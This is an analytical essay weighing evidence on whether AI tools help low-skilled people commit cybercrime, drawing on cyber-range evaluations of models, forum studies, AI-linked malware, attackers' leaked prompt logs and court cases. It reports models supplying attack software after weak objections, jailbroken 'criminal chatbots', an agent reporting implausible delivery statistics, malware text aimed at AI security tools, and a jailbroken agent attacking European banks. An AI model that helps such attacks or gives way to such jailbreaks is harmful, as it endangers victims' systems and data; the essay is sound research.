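AI agents may be weaker at avoiding detection than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an average success rate of 100% on individual network attack challenges but 52% on evasion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored almost the same on evasion, at 51%. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

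AISI has been making its exercises harder. Its earlier cyber ranges (simulated company networks) were small and undefended, and the attacker started with access to them. In May 2026 it reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one of them, a 32-step attack, in 6 of 10 attempts, and another in 3 of 10. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run without human help, though AISI had disabled their safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh argues that progress in such models changes the risks for every organisation.

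*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the new range ran automated protection software but still had no people or AI responding to incidents. The network was also small, with no real users, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Security staff as quick as those at the better of CISA's two organisations would have had many chances to interrupt an attack that long, and a novice would then have had to decide what the agent should do next. AISI did not measure how much either model would help a human attacker.

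## The study of 100 million posts on cybercrime forums

Tests and trials use researchers or volunteers in place of criminals. Real criminals discuss their tools on online forums, many of which are open to anyone. Hughes and colleagues searched these discussions for signs that AI was helping beginners into cybercrime. Their study, first released in March 2026, uses CrimeBB, a collection the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre makes available to researchers, which contains more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. Some of the forums cover cybercrime in general, while others focus on topics such as stolen accounts, video game cheating or romance scams.

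### How the researchers chose what to read

The researchers searched the 100 million posts for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write it. A single match brought in a whole thread, and the terms included common words like "model", so many of the 808,526 threads returned had little to do with AI. The researchers then dropped threads begun before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, which left 97,895. The last of these date from 10 December 2025.

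Two researchers then analysed 3,203 threads by hand, about 3% of the total. They picked 300 at random and another 300 to cover the range of topics that a sorting program had found. An LLM picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about AI coding or hacking. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The random threads were essential because about a fifth of the LLM's picks were irrelevant, and the rest made AI coding look much more common than it was and missed other uses that were more widespread. A later version of the study adds data up to 10 July 2026, but the researchers read only 575 threads for that update, and an LLM had picked 548 of them, so the part of the study that covers the newest AI relies most on the sampling method that had worked worst.

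### Two scenarios

Hughes and colleagues compare their findings with the most and least disruptive scenarios they could imagine. In the first, the "Stand-Alone Complex", a name borrowed from the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*, AI agents do most of the work of a criminal gang. One person could buy the whole system on a forum and run it for a passive income. In the second, "vibercrime", AI coding tools save skilled programmers some time and let more beginners into cybercrime, where they sell fragile programs they don't understand, but criminal businesses otherwise work as before.

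The scenarios are based on a comparison between criminal groups and small technology start-ups without investors. Such a group has to overcome barriers to entry, such as a lack of skill, and then find a way to grow. Growth brings bottlenecks and attention from defenders, and eventually the group runs short of victims or loses out to imitators. AI coding tools help mainly with the barriers to entry.

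A standard formula from computing shows why faster coding may change little. If coding makes up a share *p* of the work and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole business speeds up by a factor of

*1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)*

If coding is 10% of the work and AI makes it ten times faster, the business gets through its work only about 10% faster. The formula doesn't apply to a beginner who can't write the code at all and may be unable to start the business without AI. But a beginner who can download a working script doesn't need to write the code.

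The Stand-Alone Complex would also run into economic limits. If many people bought the same automated gang, the gangs would compete for the same infected machines, servers and customers.

### Who benefited from AI coding tools

Up to the end of 2025, most forum members who reported success with AI coding tools already knew how to program. They used the tools for ordinary software tasks, often in legitimate jobs or hobby projects. Many said that users need to know what to ask for and how to tell what has gone wrong.

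Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using an LLM to discover a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve the harmful part of a piece of malware, and no serious malware for sale with an LLM built in. Beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts than out of LLMs, and sellers often give these scripts away once the scripts become less effective. When one member posted a guide to disguising malware with AI, another joked that threat analysts would soon be working an hour a day.

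Skilled hackers have a motive to say that AI is useless without skill, because their status and sometimes their income depend on their skill. One forum member quoted in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) argued that writing malware requires new ways of thinking that AI lacks, then admitted that they might just be trying to protect their own job. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found similar fears on underground forums. The beginners who complained that they couldn't get AI to produce anything useful had no such motive, so their complaints are better evidence that AI is useless without skill.

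### Bots, spam and fraud

AI made a bigger difference to schemes that already depended on automation, such as fake social media accounts, romance scams and websites that exist only to earn advertising money. LLMs fill the websites with text and help bots act more like people, so platforms have more trouble detecting them. According to the University of Edinburgh's summary of the study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, AI was used most successfully to hide patterns that platforms could detect and to run bots for fraud and misogynistic harassment.

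These schemes still took a lot of manual work and often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. One method involved copying chapters of an e-book out of ChatGPT, editing them and adding pictures.

The benefits of AI can also disappear when competitors adopt it too. Suppose a spammer runs 20 websites that each earn $15 a month, and AI makes it possible to run 200. If every competitor does the same and total advertising spending stays constant, each site earns $1.50 and the spammer still makes $300 a month. Forum members complained of falling income from 2024, though they mainly blamed Google's AI summaries and people who ask a chatbot instead of searching. Some romance scammers said they were losing victims to AI companions.

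Safeguards also slowed adoption. From late 2024, members complained that ways round the restrictions on mainstream chatbots were hard to find and usually stopped working within about a week. Models people could run on their own computers were slower and generally much worse. In 2023 one seller charged $1 for each fake nude image of a real person, which suggests most customers couldn't yet make such images themselves. Hughes and colleagues propose tracking these prices to measure how well safeguards work.

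A separate study found hardly any discussion of AI among people who commit more traditional fraud. For *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched 373,024 posts and comments, dating from 2018 to January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a large dark web forum. Only 1,102 (0.30%) contained an AI term, and 62% of those were in the hacking community. A total of eight were in the communities devoted to banks and money laundering.

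Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" the communities where people share knowledge, which is a strong word when it comes up in about 1% of posts in the hacking community and less elsewhere. The fraud communities they studied deal largely with stolen cards, forged documents and refunds rather than spam or romance scams, which may be why they found less AI than Hughes and colleagues did. A word search also misses people who use AI without mentioning it.

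### The change in 2026

In January 2026, forum members began using Claude for coding on a large scale, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. Most used it for general programming connected with their schemes rather than for malware. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get good results, and more people complained about AI-written projects that had become difficult to maintain. Some members used agents, mostly for dull administrative work and running bots. Hughes and colleagues conclude that only people who were already skilled used AI coding tools effectively.

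But the researchers also observed that members often announced they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Some of them may have been unable to write the program before. If so, AI had lowered the coding barrier for them, and the lack of a workable business stopped them. That supports the economic argument, but it is less reassuring about attackers who want to cause damage and don't need to make money.

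Many forum members had legitimate IT jobs and feared losing them to AI. Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI's most important effect on cybercrime may be to push skilled developers into it by putting them out of work.

### Learning from other offenders

Criminologists have long argued that people learn crime from other people. Social learning theory, as Dupont and colleagues summarise it, holds that much of this learning happens through imitation, and that people are more likely to offend if they associate with offenders, adopt attitudes that favour crime and expect more reward than punishment. On this account, a newcomer to a hacking forum learns techniques and comes to see hacking as normal, exciting and fairly safe.

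Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers valued the company and the identity of being a hacker as much as the knowledge. An AI instructor can explain the techniques, but it offers little of that company or identity. Members resented posts written by chatbots because they had come to the forum to talk to people. Even their interest in criminal chatbots was largely social. They speculated at length about the future of hacking and showed each other which topics the chatbots would answer questions about, usually in very general terms. The researchers conclude that others have overstated the role of such chatbots as hacking instructors.

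This is a plausible account of how people become regular offenders, but forums are a biased place to test it. People who join forums want company, and someone who learned alone from a chatbot might never post. The forums' traffic is also falling, and the remaining members are getting older. Members blame Google's AI summaries, but the same decline would occur if some would-be newcomers were asking a chatbot instead.

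Community probably matters less to someone planning a single attack, such as a student with a grudge against a school. Dupont and colleagues also think social learning theory explains why individuals take up cybercrime better than it explains how new techniques spread among criminals.

### Criminal chatbots and the claims made for them

Security companies have been much more alarmed about AI helping beginners. In late 2025 Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, wrote that criminal chatbots had "fundamentally removed some of the barriers" of technical skill. Sellers advertise these chatbots as free of the restrictions on mainstream ones. WormGPT, the first to become widely known, went on sale in July 2023. Its developer soon shut it down, citing bad publicity.

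Unit 42 examined a successor, WormGPT 4, which sellers began promoting around 27 September 2025. It cost $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life, and its Telegram channel had 571 subscribers. Another chatbot, KawaiiGPT, was free, and its makers claimed more than 500 registered users. Unit 42 got both chatbots to write ransom notes and simple malicious scripts, including a WormGPT 4 script that could encrypt files.

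This evidence is much weaker than the claim. Unit 42 described several of the scripts as rudimentary and identified no victim of either chatbot. The subscribers to a Telegram channel may include journalists, researchers and people who never bought anything. Unit 42 also wrote that KawaiiGPT let its user concentrate on breaking into the target, which is the part a beginner is least likely to manage. The page where Unit 42 published all this also advertises the company's own services. Lifetime access to WormGPT 4 cost less than five months of the monthly plan, so the sellers may not have expected customers, or the service, to last long.

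Others repeated the claim in stronger terms. Techzine's *Malicious LLMs lower the threshold for cybercrime* reported Unit 42's findings and added that attackers no longer even needed to know how to code. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, which covers the situation at the end of 2025, declared that "the barrier to entry has collapsed" but predicted that criminal AI would not explode in 2026. The company's earlier *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, written after it tested that product, advised readers to watch such chatbots rather than fear them.

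Many criminal chatbots are mainstream models with a different name. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that the security company Cato Networks traced two of them to xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral. ReliaQuest, another security company, says that building a good attack tool is expensive and difficult, so sellers mostly provide access to existing models. People who said they had developed one well-known criminal chatbot told forum members that anyone could get equal or better results from ChatGPT with its restrictions removed.

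Buyers of such products mostly pay for convenience, and perhaps not for malware at all. The security company Rapid7 found that most buyers of the chatbot FraudGPT used it to organise fraud, for example by producing fake web pages and scam scripts. But such products can improve quickly, because the seller only has to switch to a better model.

New sellers have kept appearing in 2026. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) describes one new service, and *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes another, called Luciferus. *Infosecurity Europe* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon described a surge in AI crime tools at a security conference in June. Hughes and colleagues, however, found that discussion of criminal chatbots had declined since early 2024, as members turned to mainstream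 models. The number of products on sale can rise while interest in them falls. But if these chatbots were turning beginners into capable attackers, some of those beginners would probably have recommended them, and Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of anyone reporting success.

### What forum posts miss

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out closed criminal groups and hackers who work for governments. Dupont and colleagues fill part of this gap by studying 163 threads, dating from January to July 2025, from 21 forums, some of which admit only people whom existing members have invited or vetted. They rated almost a third of the conversations as showing high technical expertise.

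Here too, members often dismissed criminal chatbots as scams or as mainstream models with a few added instructions. They mentioned 27 such products, 21 of them only once or twice. Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminals were still experimenting with AI out of curiosity, and that it showed more promise for scams than for malware. But one experienced French-speaking member called AI a weapon and worried about what a beginner who could barely code might do with it.

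Both studies depend on what people choose to post. Some people boast, and sellers exaggerate. Others complain when a tool fails but keep quiet when it works, because a good method loses value once everyone has it. Some of the supposed criminals are undercover security analysts. Malware and prompt logs recovered from attackers avoid much of this problem because they show what people did.

Hughes and colleagues reply that successful methods don't stay secret for long. Judging by past behaviour, anyone who had found a way for beginners to attack with AI would soon have sold tools or guides, and the researchers found no such market. This is a good argument about specialised tools, although the evidence would still come late if criminals used a method themselves before selling it. The argument is much less convincing for mainstream AI agents, because if attackers need only an ordinary subscription,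 forum members have little to sell them. When forum members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents.

Timing is the biggest limitation. Dupont and colleagues' data end in July 2025, and Hughes and colleagues' main sample ends two months before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, one of the models that solved RAND's harder challenges. Only the 575 threads from the update overlap with the agents of April 2026, and only by about three months. Hughes and colleagues advise policymakers not to panic, but the wording in the University of Edinburgh's summary, "don't panic yet", fits the evidence better. The posts give good reason to think that the chatbots of 2023 to 2025 did not produce a wave of capable beginners on open forums, but they show little about beginners who can hand most of an attack to an agent.

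## Malware samples and prompt logs recovered from attackers

Boasting distorts malware samples and prompt logs much less than it distorts forum posts. Security companies get the samples from customers' machines and from websites where people upload suspicious files. Prompt logs tend to come from attackers who exposed them by mistake. Neither is a random selection of criminal activity, and each company uses its own criteria for what counts as AI-related.

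### Malware that calls a model

An attacker may use an LLM to write malware that then runs like any other program. Alternatively, the malware may contact an LLM while running on the victim's machine, for instance to get its next command. When Unit 42 wrote about these two uses, it had seen attackers test both but had not seen a meaningful change in what their attacks could do.

Malware that calls a model is much easier to recognise, because it usually contains the address of an AI service or the instructions it will send. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a toolkit from the technology company Cisco that searches for such traces with up to 24 filters. It uses information about files without opening them. The search would miss a program written with ChatGPT if somebody had removed all signs of ChatGPT's use. The toolkit's definition of AI-integrated malware also includes malware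 that attacks AI systems, so a count based on it would cover more than malware that uses AI.

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* listed five malware families (groups of closely related programs) with what it called novel AI capabilities.

| Family | What it does | Role of AI | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Gives an attacker remote control of a machine | Contains text aimed at AI-based security tools | Seen in operations |
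| PROMPTFLUX | Installs itself behind a decoy program | Asks Google's Gemini to rewrite its code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Encrypts files for ransom | Has a model write scripts as it runs | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Collects documents and system information | Gets its commands from a model | Seen in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Steals access keys from software developers | Uses AI tools already on the victim's machine to find more | Seen in operations |

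Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't say that FRUITSHELL calls a model. Of the other four programs, only PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT had been observed in real operations. PROMPTFLUX's developer had disabled its self-rewriting function in some samples, and Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a device or network. Two working examples are weak evidence for Google's claim that AI misuse had entered a new operational phase.

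The recovered samples also reveal very little about novices. Google attributes PROMPTSTEAL to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, which used it against Ukraine. The malware asked an LLM for commands for routine jobs such as listing the computer's details and copying documents. APT28 could surely have written those commands itself, so it was not using the model to make up for a lack of skill. Calling a model also makes malware depend on an outside service that may cut it off, and Google says it disabled the assets behind PROMPTFLUX.

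Later examples are more ambitious. In February 2026 Google described HONESTCUE, which experimented with using Gemini to generate code that fetches further malware. A later Google update described PROMPTSPY, which uses a model to interpret the state of the victim's system and generate suitable commands. By 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a move from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems. Novices often don't know what to do once they are inside an unfamiliar network, so malware that can choose its own next step would matter more to them than any of the five earlier families.

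### Inferring that AI wrote a script

Malware written with AI is much harder to identify if it doesn't use AI when it runs. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* shows how a security company goes about it. On 3 June 2026 an attacker entered an organisation's network with stolen login details and within minutes ran a script that listed the network's users, computers and groups. Huntress rebuilt the script from its monitoring records and called it "undeniably AI-generated". Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* dates the Huntress report to 8 July.

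Huntress had no prompt log, so its case rests on the script's style and on things left in the code:

- The title includes the words "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED". Huntress takes this to mean that the attacker kept pasting error messages into a chatbot until the script ran.
- An example server name is still in place where the real one should be.
- The script tries five ways of finding the same server, although a human author would normally choose one or two.
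- It prints its messages in several colours and produces a web page summarising the results, which a thief hardly needs.

Each of these has another possible explanation. A person sharing a script online might well call it "fully fixed", and some programmers like colourful output. Huntress considers the server name the most glaring evidence, but names like this are also common in code that people copy from the internet. Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, says in an interview for *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026) that malware authors were already copying example code, including placeholder names, before they had LLMs.

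Kaye looks for a tidy comment above each function, uniform log messages with good spelling, and emojis, but warns that not all code with these features comes from an LLM. Comments also disappear when an author compiles a program into a form the machine can run directly. The script Huntress found was in a language that stays readable, so it gave analysts far more information than a compiled program usually does.

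How much such signs prove depends on how common AI-written scripts are. Suppose that 80% of AI-written malicious scripts look like this one, compared with 5% of those written by people. If AI writes a share *b* of all malicious scripts, the probability that AI wrote a script with these signs is

*0.80b / (0.80b + 0.05(1 − b))*

The probability that AI wrote the script is only about 25% if AI writes 2% of malicious scripts, but 94% if it writes half of them. These invented numbers illustrate why the same evidence is more convincing in 2026 than it would have been in 2023. Huntress is probably right that AI wrote the script, given how many people now code with AI and how many signs it found together, but "undeniably" is too strong.

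Even if AI did write the script, the attacker wasn't necessarily a beginner. The attacker was already inside the network, and ready-made tools for mapping networks have existed for years. The intruder used one later in the same attack to look for shared folders. Huntress writes that AI coding lets "mediocre" attackers produce their own single-use scripts, but also that AI wasn't "changing the game" in this incident. A competent attacker may not have bothered to correct the unedited server name, because the script would have used it only if its other methods of finding the server had failed.

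Identifying AI-written malware by its style also biases the collection. Someone who understands code is more likely to edit what a model wrote, and editing removes the stylistic signs. The samples that analysts recognise as AI-written are therefore probably more amateurish than AI-assisted malware in general.

### Unit 42's 405 samples

The largest count of AI-linked samples comes from Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). The team collected 405 different files from its company's malware analysis service, published research and VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. Its criteria were deliberately broad, and a file qualified if AI was part of how it worked, reached victims or was branded. A program that secretly mined cryptocurrency could qualify just by having "ChatGPT" in its filename.

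Unit 42 then searched for the same files in records from customers of its parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Twelve of the files, or 3%, had appeared on customers' computers. Between 15 and 20, or about 4%, had appeared in data from the company's sandbox service, which receives suspicious files from customers' firewalls and computers.

Most of the other files were demonstrations, tests or researchers' submissions. The largest group was code published to show that a technique was possible. Some of the ransomware, for example, demanded payment to an address from which nobody could collect the money. Other files came from organisations checking whether their defences would catch AI malware they had read about. These organisations often uploaded the same file several times in a short period, during business hours. A third group was ordinary malware posing as an AI product. Unit 42 doesn't give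 the size of each group, but its findings suggest that the number of AI malware samples in public collections is not a reliable measure of attacks.

AI's role is doubtful even in some of the 12 files that reached customers. Unit 42's list of them includes eight versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers think someone wrote partly with an LLM, although its text mentions seven. The other four files were:

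- a fake recipe app that installed a backdoor;
- a fake Dropbox installer, also carrying a backdoor;
- an infostealer that arrived through an AI-enabled chain of infection;
- a malicious file that Unit 42 included because attackers had distributed it alongside AI-branded bait.

Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 samples as calling a model. The recipe app was by far the most widespread, reaching more than 50 organisations and setting off over 9,600 alerts. Unit 42 credits its spread to AI branding, so this "AI-enabled" sample may not have needed AI.

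Unit 42 also cites FunkSec's seven builds in six days as a sign that its author used an LLM. This is weak evidence, because programmers often build the same program several times in one day. Other researchers' assessments are better evidence that the author used one.

### What the 3% figure measures

The figure covers one company's customers, who pay for security software and are probably better protected than households or small charities. The records from their computers run from December 2024 to June 2025, so the 12 files could not include any that first appeared later. The records end more than a year before Unit 42 published its analysis and about eight months before Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

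Unit 42 searched by hash, a digital fingerprint that identifies exact copies of a file. This works well for malware that criminals distribute widely, but badly for a script that AI wrote for one attack. Huntress expects that nobody will reuse the script it found in exactly the same form. A hash search would therefore miss much of the malware that matters most here, which is what beginners had AI write for their own use.

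Unit 42 also doesn't report what share of ordinary samples on VirusTotal reach a Palo Alto customer, and many may never do so. If the share were also 3%, AI-linked malware would be no less successful than the rest. The data therefore don't fully support SecurityWeek's headline, *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*.

Unit 42 concludes that AI makes malware easier to create, but that malware authors have not managed to use it to get past defences. It bases the first claim on the number of samples in its collection. But if most of them came from researchers and security teams, they are hardly evidence of what AI does for criminals, let alone for beginners. The second claim has somewhat better support, since all 12 files triggered alerts, but Unit 42 looked only for files that somebody had already identified.

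Palo Alto Networks sells the products that caught the 12 files, and the analysis advertises them at the beginning and end. This doesn't make the count wrong. The same team wrote in much more alarming terms in late 2025 about criminal chatbots removing skill barriers. Alarm about a threat and reassurance that a product stops it can both help sell the product, so it is safer to rely on Unit 42's numbers than on its tone.

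### Prompt logs from attackers' computers

Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published a study in August 2026 of records left on computers by AI tools such as Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that attackers had accidentally exposed the records online, so the study may miss the most careful attackers. But the logs come from people using agents, unlike most of the forum posts.

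The team describes its collection as "a significant corpus" of files, not as a number of attackers, and presents case studies chosen to cover the range of what it found. The case studies can show what some attackers did, but not how many did it. The team sorted the activity into three kinds: writing malicious software, running criminal operations on a larger scale, and looking for vulnerabilities. Some people looking for vulnerabilities wanted to report them for a reward, which is often legal.

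One attacker with little understanding of programming used an AI tool to build software for denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic from many machines. The attacker's questions showed that they didn't know how the software worked. They got the basic functions they asked for, but had trouble fixing faults and had to keep persuading the model to continue. Cisco Talos says the attacker might have been able to make money from such attacks, but doesn't say that they did.

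In another case, the operator of a bulk-mail system sent real messages to old addresses to find out which still worked. The system could handle tens of millions of records. AI was its main developer and ran the servers, often on instructions as short as "u do it". A signature that email providers use to check senders failed throughout the recorded period, and Gmail eventually began to limit the messages. The AI spent a substantial share of the sessions fixing problems its earlier changes had caused.

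Cisco Talos rates the mail operator as intermediate to advanced at running email systems and novice to intermediate at software development. The operator's knowledge of email helped when the AI produced implausible statistics, such as a report that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived. The operator noticed and told the AI to investigate. Someone new to bulk email might have believed the report, much as a beginner in DFRLab's 2023 experiment lost an hour to a convincing wrong answer from ChatGPT.

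A third attacker, apparently a French speaker, used AI to turn public research on a known software flaw into a system for stealing passwords and access keys. The code mislabelled vulnerabilities and had features that didn't work as advertised, but Axios reports that the attacker scanned 9,180 machines and took login details and source code from 54 of them, or about 0.6%. A tool that is bad by professional standards can still do harm when it takes little effort to try on thousands of targets.

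Cisco Talos assessed this person as a novice-to-intermediate software developer with intermediate skill at running systems and intrusions. Axios mentions only the software development skill, which makes the case sound like a near-beginner's success. None of the three cases clearly shows someone starting from nothing. Even the denial-of-service attacker seemed to already control nearly 2,000 Android TVs.

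### Novices and experts

Cisco Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. Unsophisticated attackers could build malicious projects that technically worked, but the projects had limited functions and the attackers struggled to improve them. Experts built highly effective platforms for breaking into systems, or automated the search for zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. They could then disclose or sell these flaws, depending on their aims.

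This appears to conflict with the RAND trial's limited evidence that chatbots helped novices more than people with technical backgrounds. Both could be true if novices gain more in classroom exercises and experts gain more in real crime. The trial measured whether people finished set exercises, so AI could not improve the result of anyone who would have finished an exercise without it. Crime has no such limit, and an expert who could already find one vulnerability may use AI to find twenty.

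Comparing novices with experts also makes it easy to underrate them, since a person who can't program but ends up with working attack software has gained a new ability. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a case recovered from more than 1,000 agent sessions. The attacker was apparently low-skilled but achieved far more than the novices described by Cisco Talos.

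### Safeguards in the logs

Cisco Talos found that safeguards gave little protection. Most attackers got the output they wanted without sophisticated methods, across different models and platforms. In the denial-of-service case, the model's responses contained repeated and increasingly forceful objections, but only after it had supplied the basic software.

Hughes and colleagues took a more favourable view of safeguards, based on forum members' complaints about them. The two groups of researchers may differ partly because they found their evidence in different ways. Suppose 100 people ask an agent for malware, and 70 give up when it refuses, but the other 30 persist and build something. A company that later finds some of those 30 projects will see safeguards failing nearly every time, even though they stopped most of the people who tried. Forum posts may have the opposite bias, because people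 complain more readily than they report success.

The cases still show that attackers can get past safeguards without much expertise, which is bad news for developers. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models were "in a tough spot" because they also have to help people who test security or research vulnerabilities for a living. He advised companies to build their own defences rather than trust the models' safeguards. The advice is sensible, but Cisco, like Palo Alto Networks, sells such defences.

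### Evidence of skill

A finished malware sample shows how well the program works, but rarely how much the attacker contributed. A prompt log can show which decisions the attacker made, which they left to the AI, and how they reacted when something broke. Some forum members write posts to impress an audience, but few people write prompts for that reason.

Prompt logs can also contain information that attackers would never post publicly. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes an Iranian government-backed group that asked Gemini for help with a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key. The mistake helped Google disrupt the group's campaign. Google could also see that the group, which had previously relied on public tools, was now using AI to research malware of its own.

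But delegating a task doesn't prove that someone couldn't do it. Trend Micro examined session logs from a person who controlled a network of infected computers by giving an AI instructions in Russian, without typing a command into the control software. A beginner might work this way out of necessity, and an expert might do so to save time. Questions and mistakes are better evidence of skill than short instructions. The denial-of-service attacker asked questions that someone who understood the software wouldn't have needed to ask, while the bulk-mail operator spotted errors that a beginner would probably have missed.

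In the French speaker's case, Cisco Talos had the tools, their output and the attacker's standing instructions to the AI, but no conversation, so its estimate of that person's skill is less certain. Even a complete log doesn't show what the attacker would have done without AI. The bulk-mail operator might have hired a programmer, and the denial-of-service attacker might have rented an attack service or given up.

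## Attacks attributed to people with little skill

A criminal case can provide an identified person with a known background, which malware samples and most prompt logs lack. Police can search a suspect's home and ask what the suspect knew before using AI. But a court can convict someone of creating malware without deciding whether they needed AI to do it, so a conviction seldom settles how much the AI mattered.

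### A conviction in Japan

In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court convicted Ryuki Hayashi, 25, of creating a computer virus with generative AI and sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years. *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024) relays Japanese reports that this was the country's first conviction for a crime involving generative AI.

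Hayashi looks like a clear example of a novice enabled by a chatbot. FRIDAY DIGITAL's *A 25-year-old IT amateur man “abused ‘wild generation AI'* calls him an amateur, and The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) describes him as unemployed. According to Arab News Japan, he admitted the allegations and said he had thought he "could do anything" with AI. Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* reports his claim that the code took less than six hours.

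Hayashi wrote the program around 31 March 2023. That year, Trend Micro found that all of ChatGPT's malicious code needed repair. He also had to combine several malicious designs into one program, which GPT-3 could do only on a small scale in Botacin's tests. Hayashi may have known more than the word "amateur" suggests, or his program may have been simple. The six-hour figure comes from Hayashi himself.

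Police arrested him in March 2024 for using a forged identity card to get a SIM card, and they found the malware on a computer they seized from his home. They then charged him with creating it, not with attacking anyone. The case therefore doesn't show whether he could have got the program onto a victim's machine or collected a ransom, the steps where a beginner would probably have had the most trouble.

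### Teenagers and ChatGPT

In February 2025 Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 over fraudulent accounts at the phone company Rakuten Mobile. The Japan Times (2025) reports that police believed the boys had obtained at least 2,500 phone lines in about six months and sold them for cryptocurrency worth about ¥7.5 million. The arrests concerned only 105 lines. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also describes a leak at Rakuten Mobile in which a third party used illegally obtained logins to see customers' confidential communications data.

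The boys automated the sign-ups with a program they had made themselves, and they also used ChatGPT. But The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025) reports that they are believed to have bought more than 3 billion IDs and passwords from an acquaintance. The program would have been useless without those stolen logins. The boys got the hard part from the criminal market, as beginners did before ChatGPT.

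A larger theft led to another arrest that December. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) says a high school student from Osaka used a program he created with ChatGPT to take about 7.25 million membership records from the internet cafe chain Kaikatsu Club. He admitted the charges.

A later case shows that "created using ChatGPT" can mean very different things. Police say that in November 2025 a boy cancelled 46,812 accounts on Bandai Channel, a streaming service that had to shut down briefly as a result. Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* says that he used ChatGPT to create a malicious program. However, he had started learning to program around the fourth grade of elementary school, and he found the weakness in the company's system himself. Hiru News quotes him as saying that he wrote the original code,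 turned to ChatGPT because the code was running slowly, and finished the job in a different programming language.

On that account, ChatGPT made a capable programmer's attack faster. The Kaikatsu Club suspect may have been in a similar position. He told investigators that it was fun to find vulnerabilities, which suggests he had some idea how to look for them.

### The ransomware seller

Anthropic can sometimes judge a user's skill better than the police can, because it can see what the user asked its models to do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a UK-based criminal who had been selling ransomware on dark web forums since at least January 2025, for $400 to $1,200 a package. Anthropic concluded that the seller appeared unable to build the more complex parts, or to fix them when they failed, without Claude's help, and it banned the account.

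This is better evidence of dependence on AI than the Japanese cases, although Anthropic hedges with "appear" and "seemingly". The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who relied heavily on Claude to write the code but showed strong knowledge of how Windows works. Unlike that developer, the UK seller apparently could not troubleshoot, since someone who understood the program could have repaired at least some of it.

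Anthropic names no victim and doesn't say how many packages the seller sold. Customers could already get similar products, such as LockBit, at a similar price. AI may therefore have let one more person sell such products without making them any easier to buy.

Hughes and colleagues could easily have missed an advertisement like this one in their forum research. They found threads by searching for terms related to AI, and a ransomware seller has little reason to tell customers that a chatbot wrote the product.

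### Two French-speaking attackers in 2026

Faisal's *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* summarises the best-documented low-skill case so far, from an investigation that the security company SOCRadar published on 20 November 2026. Over nine days, an attacker gave an AI agent 1,801 orders in plain, misspelled French. The agent did the technical work, sending 5,779 requests to its model and attacking more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls. Investigators found 10 GB of stolen data and all the prompts on a server that the attacker had left open.

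Misspelled orders don't prove a lack of skill, but 1,801 of them give analysts many chances to judge whether a person understands what is happening. Leaving the server open was a beginner's mistake. The attacker was still persistent, averaging about 200 orders a day. Few of RAND's novices had reason to work that hard, and an agent may help determined beginners far more than curious ones.

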